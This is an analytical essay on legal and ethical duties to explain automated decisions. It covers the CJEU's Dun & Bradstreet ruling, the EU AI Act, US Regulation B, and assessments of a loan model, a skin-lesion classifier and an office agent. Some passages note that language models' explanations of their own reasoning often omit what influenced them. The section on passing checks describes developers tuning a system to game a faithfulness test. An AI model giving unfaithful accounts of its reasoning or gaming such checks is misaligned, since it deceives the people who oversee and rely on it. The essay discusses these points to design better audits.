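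According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency gave CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough.

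CK sued again, and a second Austrian court had to work out what the agency had to tell her. It appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

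The information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment was that she could not afford €10 a month. The Austrian court worried that a right to information would be useless if organisations could meet it with false information, and asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The agency had not refused the contract itself, but it could not rely on that after the CJEU's December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone operator could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

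### What counts as meaningful information

In February 2025 the CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It noted that the language versions of Article 15(1)(h) differ. The Dutch text calls for useful information and the Romanian for relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can imply both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons, so the article gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism functioned and of the result.

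The court held that an organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "mechanism" might suggest a mechanistic explanation, and the court ruled out the most literal version of one. An organisation cannot merely send a complex mathematical formula or describe every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However, a formula as short as the bank's might well be acceptable.

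The court also held that an organisation still has a duty to explain when the operations are complex. This is the clearest difference between the GDPR and the expert group's guidelines, which allow records and audits in place of an explanation when a model is a black box. A bank that refuses loans automatically, using a model it cannot explain, might satisfy the guidelines and still break the law.

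The duty is easier to meet than it sounds. For profiling like CK's, the CJEU wrote that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended such counterfactual explanations partly because they do not require opening the black box. The court did not make counterfactuals compulsory or declare them adequate in every case. But if a bank can find one by running its model on altered applications, it can probably explain a refusal without knowing what any layer of the network computes.

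A counterfactual can leave out the factor that matters most, as with the hidden postcode rule. The judgment offers some protection because it also requires the explanation to let people understand which of their personal data the organisation used. An applicant from a listed postcode should therefore learn that their postcode was used and could ask why, but would not necessarily learn that it took ten points off their score.

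The phrase "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain how it reached the unfavourable assessment, including why this differed from the favourable result it had sent to CK. A plausible account of some other calculation would not meet this requirement. This should worry any organisation that plans to rely on a language model's explanations of its own decisions, because such explanations often omit what influenced the model's answers.

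### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Protecting secrets may limit what a person is told, but it cannot justify withholding all information. An organisation that believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

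This resembles AI4People's recommendation that judges should be able to scrutinise algorithmic decisions. It also partly solves the problem of explanations that nobody can check. CK's expert had wanted to give her everything needed to verify the agency's account, including a formula she might not have been able to use. Under the judgment, she is entitled to an account she can understand, and an official with access to the secret material can check whether it is true. This works only if the official has the time and skill to do so. In CK's case, the city council had accepted the agency's answer without requiring more.

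A more basic limit is that these GDPR rights apply only to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer seriously considers each application and sometimes departs from the model's recommendation, Article 22 probably does not cover a refusal. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not count, so Article 22 would still apply if the officer simply followed every recommendation. Many lending decisions presumably fall between these two cases.

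### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act covers some of that middle ground. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Robbins drew a similar line between loan refusals and blocked cards.

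Recital 27 refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. It takes up the seven requirements that the group derived from its principles, such as human oversight, transparency and accountability, and calls them non-binding ethical principles. It does not adopt the group's principle of explicability by name. It describes transparency as allowing "appropriate traceability and explainability" and as informing deployers about a system's capabilities and limitations. The flexible reading clearly influenced this wording, but the recital mentions traceability and explainability together and does not present either as a substitute for the other.

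Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. Where appropriate, these instructions cover how well the system performs for particular groups, which the bank would need to know before using a model on newcomers to the country. Providers must include information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that its neural network cannot produce such information, so there is nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that the bank could interpret the results.

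Under Article 14, providers must also build systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight by the loan officer, who has two minutes for each file and sees the words "high risk" on a screen, would be poor evidence of compliance.

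Unlike the requirements above, Article 86 gives the refused applicant a direct right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

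An applicant could use Article 86 even if a loan officer made the final choice, because the decision need not be solely automated. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, which leaves fully automated refusals to the GDPR. The explanation is also wider in one respect than the one CK sought, because to describe the system's role, the bank would have to explain what its officer did with the estimate as well as how the model produced it. The Act does not define "main elements", which could mean the inputs that counted most or the considerations the bank uses to justify the refusal, and these may differ.

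The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers a system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for, and to build systems that record events automatically. Authorities can demand this documentation. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and testing and auditing have proved insufficient.

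### Which of these duties apply now

These rules were due to apply to high-risk credit systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for the systems in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind the bank's supplier.

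Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general application date remains 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also delayed, so a bank might argue that no system will count as high-risk until December 2027. An applicant might reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. If the applicant is right, banks already have to explain decisions based on systems whose suppliers do not yet have to help them do so.

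### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to a statement of reasons when a lender turns them down, largely regardless of the technology the lender used. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) quotes the standard that the statement must be specific, give the principal reasons, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

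The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just qualified. Under the bank's original formula, the refused applicant loses 15 more points for debt ratio than the average applicant and gains 5 fewer for income, so the first method gives debt and then income. If those who just qualify have an average income of 40 and an average debt ratio of 30, the second method gives only debt. Both notices would be lawful, so the reasons in an adverse-action notice can depend on the lender's choice of comparison, as feature attributions do.

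The commentary also prohibits lenders from leaving out any principal reason, so the American notice exposes the postcode rule better than a single counterfactual does. An applicant from a listed postcode, with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 30, loses 9 points more than average because of the postcode and gains 5 fewer than average because of income. The bank would have to name the postcode, probably first. It would not have to explain why a postcode should count against anyone, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the application.

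The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, once explained what this meant for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* reports the bureau's view that lenders must give precise reasons even when a model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In practice, that would stop a lender from using such a model to refuse applicants. In a second circular, the CFPB added that lenders could not tick a box on its sample form if none of the listed reasons was the real one.

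The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said that in the meantime it would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the guidance. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026. The bureau has not confirmed this, and relying on it would be unwise.

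The duty to state reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from any circular, and applicants can sue under the statute themselves. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists changes only to the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not to the rules on stating reasons.

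Disparate impact is the harm that a neutral-looking practice does to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) says the regulation stopped supporting such claims on 21 July. An auditor can still find the postcode rule by comparing groups, but that comparison alone now gives applicants a weaker case under federal credit law, and they may have to show that the bank meant to discriminate. Individual notices therefore matter more, although they reveal patterns across groups poorly.

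Bank supervisors have added little. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses its title phrase for what most people call AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions and tells examiners to adjust their scrutiny to the consequences of each use, much as the flexible reading would, but does not set supervisory expectations for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, as NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports. The criticism is fair, though a bank that refuses people without giving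 reasons already breaks Regulation B.

Some states go further. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could spot a mistyped income more reliably in a list of data than in a list of principal reasons, because the data would include the number itself.

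### How the duties compare

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, to the person affected | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Interpretable output and instructions for use | December 2027 |
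| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to deployer | A system that people can oversee and overrule | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Apparently August 2026 |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Provider to authorities | Records of the system's logic and design | December 2027 |
| Regulation B | Lender to applicant | The specific, principal reasons for a refusal | In force since the 1970s |

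The duties owed to applicants are closer to the combined reading than to the expert group's exception. Each explanation must come from a particular organisation, and neither the CJEU nor Regulation B excuses an organisation from giving one because its model is opaque. Most of the AI Act is closer to the flexible reading, since it relies on records, instructions and oversight, adjusted to the risk. But Article 86 requires an explanation in addition to these measures, whereas the guidelines would sometimes accept the measures in place of an explanation.

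The "reasons" in these laws are also less complete than a reason-giving explanation. An American notice names the factors that lowered a score, and a European counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result. In both cases, the lender does not have to justify the weight it gave to debt or to an address. An applicant who wants to dispute that weight must use the right to contest the decision or persuade a court that the factor was unlawful.

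None of these rules entitles an applicant to a mechanistic explanation, and under the GDPR a detailed description of every step would not be an adequate answer. Regulators can get closer to the mechanism through technical documentation and, as a last resort, source code, but a neural network's code and parameters do not by themselves explain its decisions. The law could still lead a lender to study a model's internals. If a bank uses a language model to read bank statements and letters, there may be no short list of inputs to vary, but the bank must still state accurately what counted against the applicant. It would then have to test the model's behaviour very thoroughly, look inside it, or use a model whose reasons it can identify.

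## What each reading asks of designers and assessors

A bank that obeys all these laws still has to decide which model to build, what to record and when an explanation is good enough. Floridi and colleagues, the European expert group and Robbins would give it different advice. None of them wrote a full specification, but their positions imply one:

| | Combined reading | Flexible reading | Robbins |
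|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must build | A system that the developer can explain to experts and to the people it affects | Logs, access for auditors and tests in proportion to the possible harm, with explanations where possible | Ordinary software or a readable model where a decision calls for reasons, and any accurate model elsewhere |
| What the deployer must keep and publish | Keep a record of who is responsible for what. Publish explanations and a route to redress | Keep logs, model versions and audit results. Publish the system's purpose, error rates and limits | Keep a list of the decisions given to machines, with evidence of accuracy. Give reasons for harmful decisions |
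| What the assessor must check | Whether explanations match the system and help the people who get them, and whether somebody bears the consequences of errors | Whether explanation was really impossible, whether outsiders can reconstruct a decision, and whether the system respects people's rights | Whether each decision calls for reasons, and whether a person can overrule the output |
| What counts as failure | Nobody can explain the system, or nobody answers for it | The safeguards are too weak for the stakes, or the developer could have explained the system and did not | An opaque model makes a decision for which someone is owed reasons |

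On the combined reading, a company that compensates everyone harmed by its unexplained system has met only half of the requirement. The flexible reading makes adequacy a matter of degree, so an assessor should write down how much evidence the stakes call for before seeing what the organisation has. Otherwise almost any collection of records can look sufficient. On Robbins's view, a system can fail before it makes any mistakes, because the fault lies in giving an opaque model certain kinds of decision at all.

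### The expert group's checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) consists of questions that organisations answer about their own systems. The group revised it after a pilot that included fifty interviews with companies. Its questions on transparency come under three headings:

- Traceability. Can the organisation trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision? Does it log the system's decisions?
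- Explainability. Did it explain the decisions to users? Does it continuously survey users about whether they understand them?
- Communication. Did it tell users about the system's purpose, criteria, limitations and error rates? Do they know they are dealing with an AI system?

Other parts of the list cover overreliance, training for the people who oversee the system, a "stop button" and independent audits.

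ALTAI's two questions about explainability concern users, whom it distinguishes from "subjects", the people a decision affects. Its introduction to the questions calls for explanations to subjects too. But a bank could explain every risk estimate to its loan officers, survey them regularly and answer yes to both questions, even if it explained nothing to applicants. The survey is also a weak test of an explanation, since people can feel they understand one that is false.

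The 2019 guidelines called traceability and audits "other explicability measures" for black boxes, but ALTAI calls them "other explainability measures". Taken literally, the new wording makes a log a way of explaining a system rather than a substitute for explaining it. Organisations using the list are not asked to show that they looked for a model they could explain. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with its requirements.

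### Verdicts on three systems

Suppose an assessor has to judge three systems. A bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk of loans from ordinary records such as income, debts and address. A clinic uses a classifier to examine photographs of skin lesions. It finds more cancers than the clinic's doctors do, but performs worse on dark skin. An office uses a language-model agent to book meetings, pay invoices and rank job applications.

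| | Combined reading | Flexible reading | Robbins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | Fail, unless the bank can explain refusals faithfully | Fail, because a readable model would probably do as well | Fail, because the bank can use ordinary software |
| Skin-lesion classifier | Pass if doctors know its limits, tell patients about them and answer for the diagnosis | Pass for groups in which it has proved reliable | Pass where a biopsy checks the result, doubtful where the patient goes home |
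| Office agent | Pass for routine tasks, fail for ranking job applicants | Pass with restricted permissions and audits, with the strictest audits for job applications | Pass for tasks that people can check, fail for ranking job applicants |

### The loan model

All three positions would lead the bank to replace its neural network, because readable models predict about as well on most records of this kind. Anyone who read the new model's formula could also spot a postcode rule. The bank would still need to compare groups, since an input that seems unrelated to ethnicity can stand in for it.

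The positions would lead to different decisions if the bank showed that every readable model would wrongly refuse many more applicants. On the flexible reading, the bank could then use the neural network, with audits and careful records. On the combined reading, as Cheon develops it, the bank might be justified in using the network but would still owe applicants whatever faithful explanation it could give, such as a tested counterfactual. Robbins would not allow the network, because somebody has to be able to say why the bank refused a particular person. The combined reading seems best here because it lets the bank avoid the additional wrongful refusals without treating the missing explanation as unimportant.

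In *Beyond the black box*, Solaimani and Long (2025) developed a scale for financial firms to measure their progress. They define explicability as transparency, interpretability and accountability, which is close to the combined reading. They adapted the levels from a privacy model used by accountants. At the lowest level, "repeatable", a firm tells people about its AI informally and responsibilities are vague. A "defined" firm can trace its AI processes and has an AI officer and procedures for redress. A "managed" firm adds external audits and public registers of algorithms, and an "optimised" one has an active ethics committee and gives stakeholders explanations in real time.

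Solaimani and Long tested the scale in interviews with 16 people from finance, technology and universities, and found that practice varied widely. One commercial bank gave both customers and staff an explanation with every loan application. A manager at another bank said the bank did not yet let its models affect customers because it could not be certain that the outputs were unbiased. A consultant said that employees at some organisations did not know what AI they had. Solaimani and Long conclude that not every firm needs to reach the highest level, so they combine a definition like Floridi's with a flexible way of applying it. Their interviews help to show which measures practitioners consider realistic, but they do not show whether applicants fare better at an "optimised" bank.

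Firms also earn credit on the scale for systematically using explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, but no level requires them to consider a readable model first. A bank that scored applicants with a short published formula might therefore look less advanced than one with a neural network and an impressive dashboard.

Herzog warned about this kind of incentive in *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* (2021). Developers can get semi-standardised toolchains for explaining black boxes, but they lack comparable tools for white-box models, which people can interpret from the start. The black box then seems easier for users to understand, even though the white box reveals more about how it works. Herzog proposes research on efficient tools for presenting white-box models to users.

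Such tools would make explanations more accurate as well as better presented. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that even interpretable models must be explained. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether an applicant has moved recently, then refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% either way. The branch for one refused applicant reads "moved recently, debt ratio above 40%". The move made no difference, so a clerk who copied this into a letter would give the applicant a false reason, whereas a good tool would list only the debt ratio.

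An assessor can check for the problem Herzog describes by asking the developer for a comparison of the black box with a well-built readable model on the same data. The assessor can also ask when the comparison was made. If the developer made it only after buying the explanation software, it probably had little influence on the choice of model.

### The skin-lesion classifier

A classifier may be more accurate than doctors for patients overall but not for some groups of them. Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's patients have skin cancer, 950 with light skin and 50 with dark skin. Doctors detect 88% of the cancers in both groups, while the classifier detects 92% in light skin and 70% in dark skin. The classifier finds 909 cancers overall and the doctors find 880, but among dark-skinned patients the classifier finds only 35 and the doctors find 44.

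The size of the gap in real systems depends on the model and the measure. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports that pooled analyses found a gap of a few points of AUROC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) reports a larger gap for SkinGPT-4, whose diagnostic accuracy differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin tones.

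In *Predictive Representativity* (2025), several cancer classifiers had an overall accuracy of about 72% on both an established set of images and a new one. The largest disparity was in precision, the share of lesions labelled malignant that were malignant. Precision was lower for darker skin in every model, while the share of cancers detected was only slightly lower in most.

Low precision can mislead an assessor, because precision, the share of flagged lesions that are cancerous, depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless lesions, whatever the patient's skin tone. In a group where 10% of lesions are cancerous, half of the flagged lesions will be cancers. In a group where only 2% are cancerous, about 16% will be. Skin cancer is rarer in darker-skinned populations, so an assessor should compare detection rates and false-alarm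 rates separately before concluding that the model is at fault.

The way an audit groups patients also affects its result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) compared the same models using three skin-tone groups and then six. For one model, the gap between groups in the share of positive cases it caught rose from 26.0 percentage points with three groups to 35.3 with six. Some of the increase may be chance, since smaller groups give noisier results, but broad groups can hide poor results for the patients the model serves worst.

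Redness is an important sign of infection and burns, but *CAMEO* (2026) notes that on dark skin it often looks purple, brown or grey. A model that had learned to look for red could therefore misjudge an infection or burn on dark skin. A heatmap would probably not reveal this problem, because it could still highlight exactly the right patch of skin. Comparing results by skin tone is a better way to find the fault, although engineers might then need to look inside the model to repair it.

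The flexible reading works well in this case. The clinic could use the classifier for light-skinned patients, publish its results by skin tone and rely on dermatologists for dark-skinned patients until the model improves. Using it for everyone would violate the expert group's condition that a black box respect fundamental rights. Withdrawing it would mean missing 38 more cancers in light-skinned patients without helping anyone else. But under the restriction, dark-skinned patients would still go without a benefit that others receive, so the clinic should treat it as temporary and pay for better data.

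The combined reading adds duties towards the individual patient. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, divide these into four levels, each with a question and a matching obligation:

| Level | Question | Doctor's obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did the doctor use AI? | Not to deceive the patient |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | To communicate the general risks of AI |
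| Interpretability | How does this particular system work? | To identify its risks for individuals and groups |
| Explainability | Why did it produce this result? | To be ready to defend or challenge the decision |

Ursin and colleagues' "intelligibility" is narrower than Floridi's, since it concerns AI in general rather than the system in question. They consider disclosure always necessary, but the other three levels of explicability depend on what the patient wants to know and what is at stake. Doctors should offer more levels if a treatment is invasive, hard to reverse or likely to reduce the patient's quality of life. An AI diagnosis of lung cancer that leads to surgery or chemotherapy calls for all four. They consider disclosure enough for a system that estimates a person's age from an X-ray.

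These criteria work for treatment but could mislead elsewhere. An age estimate might determine whether the authorities treat a young asylum seeker as a child, which is a serious consequence even though it involves no operation. In the clinic, a result of "harmless" leads to no procedure, so doctors who considered only invasiveness would explain such results least, even though an error could be fatal. They should therefore also consider whether the decision not to treat can be reversed.

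The third level is the most important for a dark-skinned patient, who should learn that the classifier misses more cancers in people like them. Popular explanation tools such as counterfactuals and feature attribution do not help much with this. Ursin and colleagues find that they reach only the fourth level, because they explain single results. A nearest-neighbour model, which compares a new photograph with the most similar stored ones, reaches all the levels. A doctor who saw that the closest matches for a dark-skinned patient all showed light skin would have good reason to distrust the result. However, such models are less accurate than deep neural networks.

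On Robbins's approach, whether the classifier must be explicable depends on what happens after it gives a result, because a biopsy normally follows only if it suspects cancer. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

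What doctors want from the system matters too. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe interviews in which some participants wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for a pathologist to examine. More mistakes are acceptable in a tool that only points out regions, provided the doctor also examines the rest of the image.

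All three readings would keep a doctor responsible for telling dark-skinned patients that a lesion is harmless. They disagree about light-skinned patients. If long-term follow-up showed that the classifier missed fewer cancers in these patients than doctors did, the flexible reading could let it tell them on its own that a lesion is harmless, but the combined reading would still require someone who could explain the result and answer for it.

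### The office agent

Passing or failing the agent as a whole makes little sense, because its tasks differ. Anyone can see a badly timed meeting on the calendar and move it, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. An applicant whom the agent ranks last may never find out, and nobody can easily check whether the ranking was right.

The agent can describe its reasons for a ranking, but language models' accounts of their own reasoning often omit factors that influenced their output, so the agent fails the combined reading on job applications. It also fails Robbins's reading because choosing between applicants requires considerations that a person can evaluate. The flexible reading could permit the ranking if audits showed that the agent treated groups fairly, but an agent can treat groups fairly and still treat individuals arbitrarily. The office would do better to let the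 agent collect the documents and have people compare the applicants.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, propose requirements for systems that explain themselves. Such a system must have a means of producing explanations, which must be correct and understandable to any typical member of their intended audience. It should also be able to adjust the timing of an explanation, giving it before, during or after an event, and the scope, covering either one event or the system's behaviour in general.

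Their running example is a smart coffee machine. Someone tries several times to order a coffee, gives up and later learns from an app that the machine was cleaning itself. The explanation is true and easy to understand, but it comes too late to be much use. Timing matters even more for the office agent, because an explanation that comes after a payment can only help someone try to recover the money, when an earlier one would have given them the chance to stop it.

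Correctness is the hardest requirement to meet. Leue and colleagues want an explanation to be deducible from "provably correct" models of the system and its context. Engineers may be able to produce such models for a coffee machine built to a specification, but nobody has one of how a large language model reasons. If applied strictly, the requirement rules out the agent's explanations of its own judgements. Leue and colleagues derived their requirements from earlier literature and checked them against two imagined traffic scenarios, so they have not shown that developers can meet them in complex systems.

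The office can partly meet it by keeping important rules outside the language model. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, built a program that schedules hospital nurses under twenty explicit policies, each with a penalty for breaking it. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, and the penalty for giving a nurse days off that are not consecutive is 3. When someone asks why a nurse has a certain shift, the program checks what would have happened otherwise. If removing nurses would have left only one on a night shift that needs three, the penalty would have been 7, and the program can give understaffing as the reason.

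This explanation is faithful because the policies it cites are the ones that shaped the schedule. An office could use similar rules to control its agent. For example, if a supplier's bank details had changed, ordinary software could block any payment to that supplier until an employee had phoned them. If a manager asked why the supplier's invoice was still unpaid, the software could correctly cite that rule as the reason.

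The method is limited because the rule would never apply if the office relied on the agent to notice changed bank details and the agent missed the change. The software could then truthfully report that no rule had prevented the payment, but that would not explain the mistake. So the software should also compare the bank details itself. The office can prove that its rules work as written, but it has to test how well the agent reads an email. This arrangement borrows from Robbins by putting the considerations people already know into an ordinary program, but it still leaves useful work for the language model.

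### Passing a check without serving its purpose

The combined reading is especially vulnerable to explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful. Ursin and colleagues describe a system that writes reports on X-rays of hip fractures. On a ten-point scale, physicians rated its text 7.0 on average, heatmaps 4.4 and the two together 8.8. These scores measure what physicians liked, so a fluent report unrelated to how the model reached its result might score just as well.

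The test with changed postcodes, which the bank could run on a language model, would detect this too. In the clinic, an assessor could remove the ruler from photographs that contain one and, for each diagnosis that changed, check whether the original explanation had mentioned the ruler. It is best not to tell the developer in advance which features the test will cover, because the developer could train the system to mention only those.

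Under the flexible reading, a careless assessor could accept a complete log that nobody reads. ALTAI includes questions about whether an organisation has adequate logging and whether independent parties can audit the system, but not about whether anyone reads the entries. Reading a few entries at random does not help much. If a fault appears in five of the office agent's entries and a reviewer reads a random 2% of them all, the reviewer has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault.

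With management's permission, the assessor could plant a harmless fault, such as a duplicate invoice from a dummy supplier, and measure how long staff take to notice it. The assessor could also choose ten past actions and ask someone who did not build the agent to reconstruct them from the records. If the reconstructions go very well but nobody notices the invoice, the office needs automatic alerts and a person with time to deal with them, rather than more detailed logs.

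A named officer may have no power to intervene. Appointing an AI officer is a fairly early step on Solaimani and Long's scale, and one of their interviewees distinguished being accountable from behaving accountably. The literature they review recommends ethics boards that can veto projects, as boards in hospitals and universities can. But another interviewee described an advisory board as a source of guidance and an "ethical compass". A board that can only give guidance could not stop a head of lending from keeping a biased loan model.

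The officer's record may not show whether the officer can stop a system in practice, since an officer who has never stopped one may have had no reason to. A drill would be more informative. On an ordinary working day, the officer orders a pause, and the assessor records how long the system keeps running and whether a manager reverses the order. The assessor should also find out whether the officer reports to someone whose bonus depends on the system.

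Robbins's approach has a similar weakness, because an organisation can say that people are able to check an output when they never do. The clinic might say that a biopsy could verify any of the classifier's results, but biopsy only the moles the classifier flags. An assessor should ask the clinic to re-examine a random sample of patients whose moles were classified as harmless, including enough dark-skinned patients to detect a difference in accuracy between skin tones.
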